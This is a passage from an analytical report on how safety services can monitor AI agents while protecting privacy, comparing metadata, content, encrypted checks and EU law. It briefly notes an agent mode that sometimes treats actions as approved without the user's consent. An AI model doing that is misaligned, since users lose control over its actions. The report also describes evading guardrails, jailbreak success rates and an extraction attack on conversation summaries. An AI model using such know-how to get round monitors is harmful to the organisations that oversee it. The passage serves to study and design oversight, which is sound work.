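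|---|---|---|
| Coarser tool categories | `schedule_dialysis` becomes "calendar" | differences between tools in the same category |
| Rounded times and sizes | 09:14:07 becomes 09:00 | small delays, and exact matches with other logs |
| Rotating identifiers | each user gets a new code every week | slow changes in one user's behaviour |
| Short retention | the service deletes records after two weeks | evidence about older incidents |
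| Separate sessions | runs share no identifier | misuse spread over several runs |

Replacing tool names with broader categories could hide a patient's treatment, but the names can be valuable for detecting misuse. In *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on 1,252 tool calls that other researchers had labelled safe or unsafe. A classifier given only the tool's name had an F1 score of 0.846, compared with 0.879 for one also given the task, the arguments and earlier steps. This result may be specific to these benchmarks, in which some tools could appear mostly in unsafe calls. Still, a category that covers both reading and deleting files would probably discard useful evidence.

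Rounding can make people much harder to single out. In the earlier example, a colleague knew four things about when Ruth used certain tools, and each was true of one employee in 20. Suppose that rounding the times makes each true of one employee in four. The expected number of other employees who match all four by chance is then

$$4{,}000 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^4 \approx 16$$

Before rounding, it was 0.025. Rounding a single field may achieve much less. In Dangol's test, rounding sizes up to a power of two left accuracy at 99% because the classifier could use other signals. The classifier identified workflows from network traffic, not people, but a record with rounded sizes and exact times could have the same weakness.

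Rotating identifiers have a similar problem. If Ruth is the only employee who uses a translation tool on Sunday nights, giving her a new code every week will not hide her for long. With rotation, though, the organisation can keep the list that matches codes to names, so it can follow up an alarm without telling the service who the alarm is about.

Keeping records only briefly limits what a thief or a court could obtain later, but not what the service can infer when it receives them. Customers also have to trust the service to delete the records. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that gives each encryption key an expiry date and then erases the key, which makes the data unreadable. Outsiders cannot verify that this happens on time, because the system depends on a clock that its operator controls. But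 if the operator sets the clock far back, new keys will already have expired and users' devices will stop sending data.

Separating sessions may also help, since Duan and colleagues' observer inferred more from four linked runs than from one. But those runs included arguments and results. Duan and colleagues didn't test linked runs with metadata alone, so the benefit for metadata is unknown.

### Checking data without reading it

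Coarser records always give the service less evidence. Another approach is to let a program check detailed records, possibly including content, while the people who run the service see only a limited result.

| Approach | What leaves the customer | What the service learns |
|---|---|---|
| Local classification | a verdict, such as "suspicious" | the verdict |
| Attested confidential computing | encrypted records | what an agreed program releases, and possibly sizes and timing |
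| Encrypted inference | encrypted numbers | sizes and timing of requests |
| Differentially private totals | records that a trusted program combines | approximate totals for many users |

The simplest of these is local classification, in which the customer runs a classifier supplied by the service and returns only the verdict. Luo and colleagues' classifier took about half a second on one processor core to turn a call and its context into numbers, and about 19 microseconds to score them.

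Small models vary widely in quality. On 416 calls, StepGuard-4B, a safety model with about four billion parameters, had an F1 score of 0.882, while Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, with 0.6 billion, scored 0.411. Luo and colleagues used compressed versions of both and could not rule out that the models had seen some of the calls in training. Cheu and colleagues rejected local classification for phones because small models limit its quality and a heavy workload slows the device. For a safety service, an intruder who controls the customer's computer could also replace the classifier or forge its results.

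### Hardware that proves what it runs

Confidential computing uses special hardware to guard against forgery. It runs programs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The environment can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the exact program it is running. A customer could use an attestation to check a service's program before sending it any data, and a service could use one to check that a customer's classifier is genuine.

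*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used attestation to prove that an agent's guardrail had run. A guardrail is a program that checks the agent's requests and answers. The researchers ran an OpenClaw agent and an open-source guardrail on protected hardware at Amazon. Anyone who received an answer could verify the proof without seeing the agent's private instructions. Verification detected every simulated attempt to alter the guardrail, the answer or the proof.

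The protected hardware made guardrails and answers 25–38% slower, and each proof took another tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small ordinary server the researchers used for comparison. The proof shows only that the guardrail ran, and in one test the guardrail found just 54% of unsafe messages. A malicious developer could also study the guardrail's public code to find ways around it. The agent sent its prompts to an outside model provider, so the content did not stay inside the protected hardware.

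Confidential computing has its own metadata leaks. Cheu and colleagues list the lengths of encrypted data, program timing and memory access patterns as side channels that their system does not yet close. The user's internet address is another leak. According to InfoQ (2025), Google's Private AI Compute, which runs AI features for phones in protected hardware, uses relays run by outside companies to hide that address from Google.

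Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) surveyed the field in *When Agents Handle Secrets* and judged that some of this hardware is mature enough for targeted uses. They found no established framework that protects an agent's whole workflow, including its memory, its tools and the other agents it works with.

### Checks on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the holder of the key can read. Luo and colleagues used it to build SealCall, which checks a tool call before an agent carries it out. The customer's software turns the user's task, the proposed call and relevant earlier steps into a list of numbers and encrypts the list. The safety service compares the encrypted list with encrypted examples of unsafe calls and returns encrypted similarity scores. The customer's software decrypts the scores and blocks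 the call if the highest score is above a threshold.

Encrypted scoring hides the content and the decision from the service, but not when each request arrives or how large it is. In a typical configuration, scoring took 0.176 seconds, about 9,000 times as long as scoring the same numbers unencrypted. Including the time to prepare the numbers, each call took 0.66 seconds on average, not counting network delay. This might add half a minute for an agent that makes a few dozen calls.

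Encryption did not change any of the decisions Luo and colleagues compared. The weaknesses came from the classifier, which had an F1 score of 0.840 and blocked 11% of safe calls. The researchers also wrote 80 scenarios in which the proposed call stayed the same but the user's permission changed. Each scenario had a safe case and an unsafe case, both worded two ways, and SealCall did not get all four right in any scenario. Apparently, either turning the text into numbers lost the difference in permission or the scoring could not use it.

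*HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a whole language model. A user sends an encrypted prompt, and the server runs both the model and a guardrail on it without decrypting anything. If the guardrail rejects the prompt, the user receives a refusal instead of the answer. The prompt, the answer and whether a refusal occurred all stay hidden from the server.

The encrypted guardrails made the same decisions as unencrypted ones 99.7% of the time. The most effective, Llama Guard, reduced the average success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers from 11.0% to 7.1%. It needed about 140 GiB of extra graphics memory, or halved the number of requests the server could handle at once. It added no delay, but only because generating an encrypted answer already took longer than checking the prompt.

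Both systems can block a harmful request, but neither lets the service detect that the same customer has tried 50 times. The customer would have to report blocked requests separately, and an attacker who controlled the customer's software would have no reason to do so.

### Totals with a limit on what they reveal

A service that wants to know how common a problem is may not need individual records at all. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a published result, usually by adding random noise. A method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ by one record, and any set $E$ of possible results,

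$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, including a person's record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

Google uses this method to study Recorder, a phone app that transcribes speech. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains that a language model in protected hardware sorts transcripts into topics, such as reminders and business meetings. Google receives only the noisy totals, with $\varepsilon = 1$ per user in the published example. Cheu and colleagues say the protection applies to each upload from a device, so it is weaker for somebody who uploads several times. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reports that the system runs on ordinary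 processors, handles up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch and would have difficulty with models above 20 billion parameters.

Protecting written summaries is harder than protecting totals. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) groups similar chatbot conversations, takes at most five keywords from each sampled conversation and adds noise to the keyword counts. A language model then summarizes each group from its most common keywords. The table gives the total $\varepsilon$ for all the steps and shows how many of the topics in ordinary summaries also appeared in the private ones.

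| Total $\varepsilon$ | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Even the strictest setting has a weak formal guarantee, since $e^5$ is about 148, although the actual leakage may be much smaller. The guarantee covers only one conversation, not everything a person has written. Google or another provider would still hold the original conversations. *SHIP* (2026) instead releases a private table that analysts can reuse for many questions.

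Some systems rely on layers of practical safeguards without a mathematical guarantee. Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, uses language models to remove personal details from summaries of conversations and discards small groups. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that such safeguards can fail. Its attack on a local copy of Clio extracted the medical history from up to 65% of synthetic target conversations. An outside audit in 2026 did not identify any real users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that it did not adequately test for this kind of attack.

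For a safety service, the main difficulty with private totals is that serious misuse is rare. If each user can change a count by at most one, typical noise at $\varepsilon = 1$ is about one. A count of 3,000 failed logins would barely change, but a count of three attempted sandbox escapes could come out as one or five. Systems that discover categories from the data often withhold the smallest ones. A reliable total could still alert the service to a widespread fault, such as a software update that makes thousands of agents repeat the same failed call, but the service would need other records to identify the affected customers.

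## Whether a monitor should see content, metadata or neither

An organisation deciding what to send its safety service may hear that metadata is safe to share, because everything sensitive is in the content, and that it is useless for safety, because everything that makes a run harmful is in the content too. If both claims were true, a service that received only metadata would learn nothing sensitive but could not help detect harmful runs.

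### The argument that metadata is safe to share

The argument has three premises:

1. The service receives no content.
2. Everything sensitive about the users and their organisation is in the content.
3. A service cannot learn sensitive facts that it does not receive.

It follows that the service learns nothing sensitive.

A service meant to receive only metadata may still receive some content, depending on the product. The error message from a failed model call can repeat part of a prompt, and a developer's description of an agent can reveal a plan. This is the easiest problem to fix, because an organisation can filter out such fields.

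Metadata can be sensitive even without the content. A tool name like `schedule_dialysis` is metadata. Email addresses and timestamps are too, and together they may show that Ruth has been working at two in the morning for three weeks. She may not want an outside company to know that, and the company would not need to infer anything to find out.

The last premise leaves out what can be inferred from metadata. A person's choice of agents gives some indication of their occupation, and a classifier can recognise a company's recurring workflows from encrypted traffic. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted the same point about telephone records in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). The records showed who contacted whom, when, how and from where, but not what they said. The court found that such records, taken as a whole, could allow "very precise conclusions" about people's private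 lives, including their habits, movements and relationships.

The best reply is the weaker but true claim that metadata reveals less than content, and sometimes very little. In PrivacyTrace, a language model with only metadata did worse than guessing when it inferred users' traits, and nobody can work out a random API key from its length. But metadata may still reveal a lot, depending on how many specialised tools people choose from, how long the service can follow the same person and what other information the service has.

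### The argument that a monitor needs content

This argument also has three premises:

1. Whether a run is harmful depends on intent and detail, such as who owns the account that receives a payment.
2. Metadata does not contain the intent or the detail.
3. A monitor can detect harm only if it receives the facts that make the run harmful.

It follows that a monitor needs content.

Some harm depends on detail, as when a fraudster puts a false account number on a clinic's laundry bill. But when an agent repeats a failed call all night and runs up a €9,000 bill, the harm comes from the repetition, which is visible in the metadata.

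Metadata leaves out most details, but content often doesn't reveal the user's intent either. A user who wants to get into a neighbour's account can tell the agent that they own it. Anthropic's auto mode processes users' messages, but it still sometimes treats an action as approved when the user hasn't agreed to it.

A monitor needs only a sign that is more common in harmful runs than in harmless ones, and the website attacks in *ANT* had one. The argument's weakest premise is therefore that a monitor must receive the facts that make a run harmful. The argument fails for misuse with a visible pattern but is much stronger for misuse that looks like ordinary work.

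A service could also ask for content only after an alarm. But a payment to a false account number may never raise an alarm, in which case the service would never check the content.

A monitor needs content, or somebody who can check the content, to detect harms that leave no trace in metadata, and it will often need content to confirm an alarm. This need applies to most of the risk for an organisation that mainly fears payment fraud, but to very little of it for one that mainly fears runaway costs.

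### Two runs with the same record

Two developers could ask their agents to work on a flaw in an online shop's login page. Both agents might read the same three files, write a new file of 2.1 kB, run it twice and finish after four minutes, even though one file repairs the flaw and the other exploits it to log in as somebody else. The tool names, order, times, sizes and errors would be identical, so a monitor that saw only this metadata could not distinguish the repair from the attack.

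A rule that uses only these records cannot distinguish the two runs. They resemble the behavioural twins in *Detecting Shadow AI*, except that the names also match.

Raising alarms at random would not help. If the rule flags a share $r$ of the exploits, it also flags a share $r$ of the repairs. The formula for precision then reduces to the base rate $b$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + r\,(1-b)} = b$$

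If one such run in 1,000 is an exploit, 999 alarms in 1,000 will accuse somebody who was fixing a bug.

A monitor that could read the new file would probably detect the difference. But it could still fail to tell a similar pair apart. An intruder and a tester hired by the shop could ask their agents for the same exploit in the same words, and the only difference might be a contract that neither agent has read. Access to content makes such pairs rarer but can't rule them out.

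The thought experiment proves that identical records are possible, not that they are common. Real runs are messier, and some classifiers in *ANT* did detect malicious coding. A longer record may also help, because a developer who has fixed a flaw will probably publish the fix, while an intruder's agent may go on to contact a stranger's website. Experiments are needed to measure how often a monitor encounters runs it can't tell apart, and the rate will differ between kinds of misuse.

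### A record that hides every difference

Suppose every run produced the same record, whatever the agent did: one hour, 100 calls to "tool" and 50 MB of data. Nobody could learn about a patient's treatment or a pending bid from it, but a monitor couldn't use it to detect a break-in either.

Dangol's measure of an observer's advantage makes this exact. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a run is harmful or harmless, and a monitor raises an alarm for a share $r$ of harmful runs and a share $f$ of harmless ones. It is right with probability $(r + 1 - f)/2$, so

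$$\text{advantage} = \left|2 \cdot \frac{r + 1 - f}{2} - 1\right| = |r - f|$$

Complete protection means an advantage of 0 for every pair of runs, including pairs with one harmful and one harmless run. Then $r = f$, and a monitor that reads only this record can do no better than chance.

Partial protection leaves the monitor with a limited ability to detect harmful runs. Suppose nobody's advantage on any pair can exceed 0.05. The monitor could then find at most 5% of harmful runs without raising false alarms. If it accepted false alarms on 10% of harmless runs, it could find at most 15% of harmful ones. In that case, if one run in 1,000 were harmful, only about 0.15% of all its alarms would be correct.

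Secrecy prevents monitoring completely only when an organisation disguises all of its metadata. It could instead replace the names of its medical tools with "calendar" and "records" but leave the error counts as they are. A service that looks for stuck agents would lose nothing, but one that looks for employees who open patients' files without a reason might lose the field it needs most. Much depends on whether the same field reveals both the secret and the misuse.

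*ANT* acknowledges that attackers could use its auditing methods to infer what users do in private. A classifier that can recognise an agent's task from its traffic works as well for an eavesdropper as for a security team.

### Giving onlookers and the monitor different records

An organisation can give a safety service more information than an eavesdropper can get. It can disguise its agents' network traffic with padding, batching and dummy messages, and send the true tool names and sizes to the service in encrypted telemetry. An internet provider might then do no better than chance at guessing what the agents are doing, while the service could still detect whatever the telemetry allows.

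This removes most of the conflict between hiding from onlookers and being monitored. It doesn't help a monitor distinguish two runs whose true records are identical, or limit what the service can learn. Sending the telemetry also creates traffic. Claude Code normally sends its events every five seconds, so a busy period would produce larger batches, and the organisation would have to disguise those too.

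An organisation can also give different teams different data. According to Anthropic, an administrator can send one type of Claude Code telemetry to a separate collector. For example, the security team could receive the event for each tool call, while the finance team receives only usage and cost figures.

With separate views, the organisation has to trust the service to protect the records, restrict its staff's access and use the data only for the agreed purpose. Employees have to trust both the organisation and the service, though they probably had no say in choosing the service.

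The service has to trust that the records are true and complete. Claude Code helps somewhat: if an administrator fixes the telemetry destination in the managed settings, it removes conflicting destinations that a developer has set. Before version 2.1.217, a developer could send one type of record elsewhere. Anthropic notes that the change affects where telemetry goes, not what Claude Code collects. An intruder who controls the computer might still forge the records, though attested hardware would make that harder.

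### When missing context puts innocent people under suspicion

False alarms fall mostly on people whose legitimate work looks like misuse. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, each of whom starts ten agent runs a day, and 20 of them are security testers whose agents attack the company's own website. A classifier that finds nearly all website attacks will flag nearly all of the testers' runs, or about 200 harmless runs out of 40,000. If it makes no other mistakes, its overall false-positive rate will be only about 0.5%, but the rate for the testers will be close to 100%.

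Other people could have the same problem, though less often. An accountant may pay 300 bills on the last day of the quarter, and a nurse may open many more files than usual during an outbreak. The monitor sees the unusual activity but not the reason for it.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. *Detecting Shadow AI* points out that a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a security analyst's time. If the user has to acknowledge a message, it also interrupts somebody who did nothing wrong. The paper's detector never blocks an agent, partly because the researchers expect blocking to drive people to less visible tools. Instead, it shows the user a notice and records their acknowledgement. A service that suspended accounts based on metadata alone would need much better evidence than one that asked the user a question.

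The company can prevent many false alarms without exposing content by telling the service a few extra facts, such as which accounts belong to security testers or when the quarter ends. However, the service then learns more about those employees, and an intruder who took over a tester's account would attract less attention.

A monitor that reads content can still raise false alarms. It might flag a nurse who asks an agent about a fatal dose in order to check a prescription. Uber's monitoring system reads content, and about half of its alerts were false.

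### Four arrangements compared

The organisation can send everything, send only metadata, add content after an alarm, or check the content itself and report only a verdict.

| Arrangement | What it tends to miss | What it exposes to the service |
|---|---|---|
| Full content | harm that depends on facts outside the text, such as permission | prompts, files, tool results and any credentials in them |
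| Metadata only | misuse that looks like ordinary work, and wrong names, amounts or accounts | tools, times, habits and sometimes tasks or occupations |
| Metadata with escalation | harm that raises no alarm, and flagged runs whose content no longer exists | all the metadata, and the content of flagged runs |
| Local checking | whatever the local program misses, and patterns across several customers | verdicts and the times at which they arrive |

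Escalation can greatly reduce how much content the service reads. As an illustration, take 100,000 runs, of which 100 are harmful. Suppose a first check uses metadata and has the rates of Deep Fingerprinting in *ANT*, with a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 1.1%. A second check reads content and has the rates of the best classifier in Zavrak's study, 92.7% and 7.1%. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, the results are:

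| | Content check on every run | Content check after a metadata alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Runs whose content the service reads | 100,000 | about 1,180 |
| Harmful runs found (of 100) | 93 | 79 |
| False alarms | about 7,090 | about 80 |
| Precision | 1.3% | 50% |

Under these assumptions, the service reads 99% less content and raises far fewer false alarms, but misses 14 more harmful runs. About 1,100 of the 1,180 runs it reads are harmless, so most of the people whose content it sees have done nothing wrong.

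The real result could be much worse. The two sets of rates come from different data, and both checks might well flag a complicated but harmless run. The most serious problem is that the content check only examines runs that the metadata check has flagged, so if the metadata check misses every run that writes malicious code, even a perfect content check won't catch any of them.

Escalation also takes time. If the agent has already paid the fraudster, reading the bill may help to recover the money, but it cannot stop the payment. Somebody also has to keep the content until the service asks for it. If an organisation turns on `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` after an alarm, only Claude Code's later records will contain the extra detail.

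Under a zero-retention agreement, a model provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. This limits storage but does not in itself ban automatic checks. The provider could run a safety classifier while handling a request and keep nothing, keep only the verdict, or keep the flagged requests. These options differ greatly for the customer, so the exact terms matter more than the "zero-retention" label. If the provider has deleted the content and the organisation has kept no copy, a safety service cannot obtain it after an alarm.

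Local checking can find some harms that metadata can't, without sending content to anyone new. For the laundry bill, a program at the clinic could compare the account number on the bill with the one in the contract and report "mismatch" if they differ, so the safety service would not need to see either number. This works because the clinic knows in advance what to compare, but judging whether an unfamiliar request is malicious is much harder.

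A verdict can also be sensitive. "Suspicious" next to an employee's name is an accusation, and a manager who receives only the verdict cannot judge whether it is fair. The clinic could keep the evidence on its own systems so that the employee can contest the verdict.

An organisation can combine these arrangements. It might check payments and credentials locally, send the service metadata for detecting stuck agents and scans, and allow it to request content in a few serious cases. But if the service can lower its alarm threshold at will, it may gradually gain full access to content.

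### What EU law says about metadata

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data and does not exempt metadata. Its data minimisation principle requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for its purpose. An organisation that sends full prompts to a service that only looks for stuck agents will struggle to show that the prompts are necessary. Sending records too coarse to reveal the misuse an organisation fears may also be a problem, because it shares personal data that can't achieve the purpose.

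In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court of Justice held that an EU directive on retaining metadata was a particularly serious interference with the rights to privacy and data protection. The directive required telephone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications for between six months and two years, so that national authorities could use them against serious crime. It did not allow the companies to keep content. The court held that retention can interfere with privacy even if the information isn't sensitive and nobody has suffered inconvenience.

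However, the judges distinguished metadata from content. They held that the directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact because it gave no access to what people had said. Under EU law, collecting metadata can therefore be a serious intrusion on privacy without violating the essence of that right.

The court declared the directive invalid because its limits were inadequate. The directive covered practically the whole European population, including people with no connection to crime and those with a duty of professional secrecy. It set no objective limit on how many people could use the records and did not require a court or independent body to approve access first. The minimum retention period was the same for every category of data, however useful it was.

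This case concerned a law that forced companies to keep records for the state, so it doesn't directly decide what an employer may send to a safety service. But the court's objections are a useful guide for monitoring. Collecting every employee's records, keeping them for two years and letting all of the service's staff see them would have several of the same faults. Monitoring only the agents that can make payments, deleting the records sooner and requiring independent approval before anyone reads content would avoid some of those faults.

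### Whether a random code takes data outside the law

An organisation can pseudonymise its data by replacing employees' names with random codes and keeping the list that matches codes to names. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (September 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether such data is still personal for a company that receives it without the list.

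The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It sent 1,104 of these comments to the auditing company Deloitte, each with a random code that only the SRB could connect to a name. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments, and the EU's data protection supervisor agreed.

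The Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which held the list, but might not be for Deloitte. That exception applied only if Deloitte could neither undo the pseudonymisation nor identify people by other means, such as comparing the comments with other data.

The case was about a regulation for EU institutions, but the judgment quotes a passage saying that courts should interpret that regulation in the same way as the GDPR where the two share principles. Whether somebody is identifiable depends on all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, considering cost, time and available technology. An insignificant risk of identification does not count, for example when identifying the person is illegal or would take disproportionate effort.

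Default telemetry from somebody signed in to Claude Code seems clearly to be personal data, because it includes a named employee's email address. The question is harder when random codes replace names and addresses, because four ordinary facts about when Ruth used certain tools could still single her out among 4,000 employees. A service that kept exact times for months and could compare them with other information might therefore fail the second condition. Rounded times, short retention and codes that change would strengthen the case that the service could not identify her.

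Whether the records are personal data can also depend on who receives them. If the service passes them to an analytics company that could reasonably identify Ruth, they count as personal data for that transfer and for what the company does with them, even if the service could not have identified her itself.

An organisation that shares only coded data must still tell people who will receive it. According to the court's press release, *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), this duty applies when the organisation collects the data, and depends on whether the organisation itself can identify the people. The SRB therefore had to mention Deloitte as a possible recipient whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. By the same reasoning, an employer that collects its staff's data would have to tell them about a safety service even if it sent the service only codes. The court returned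 the case to the lower court, so this decision was not final.

The ruling also makes it difficult to argue that a prompt is not about its author. The court held that personal opinions are necessarily closely linked to the people who express them. Many prompts contain opinions, so replacing a name with a code would not break that link for an organisation that could still identify the author.

### What the AI Act requires organisations to log

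Data protection law limits what organisations collect, but the EU's AI Act will require some of them to keep records. Article 12 (European Commission, *Article 12*) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make the system's operation traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. High-risk systems include certain ones used for recruitment and credit scoring, but probably not an agent that pays a clinic's laundry bill.

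A provider must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the act. The act (European Union, 2024) sets the same minimum for organisations that use such a system, for logs they control. In both cases, other laws can set a different period, particularly laws on personal data.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amendment with the following dates:

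| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is part of a regulated product, or is one itself | 2 August 2028 |

In general, a system on the market or in use before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

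Article 12 requires logs but does not require an organisation to send them to an outside safety service. A company could therefore keep its own log for six months while the service deletes its copy after two weeks. The company's log could also provide the evidence the service needs after an alarm.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs, times, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It says many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. If a recruiter takes four minutes to approve an agent's rejection of 200 applicants, the times alone suggest that the recruiter didn't read the applications. They don't show whether the recruiter knew that reading the applications was part of the job, and the applicants' documents might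 not show it either.
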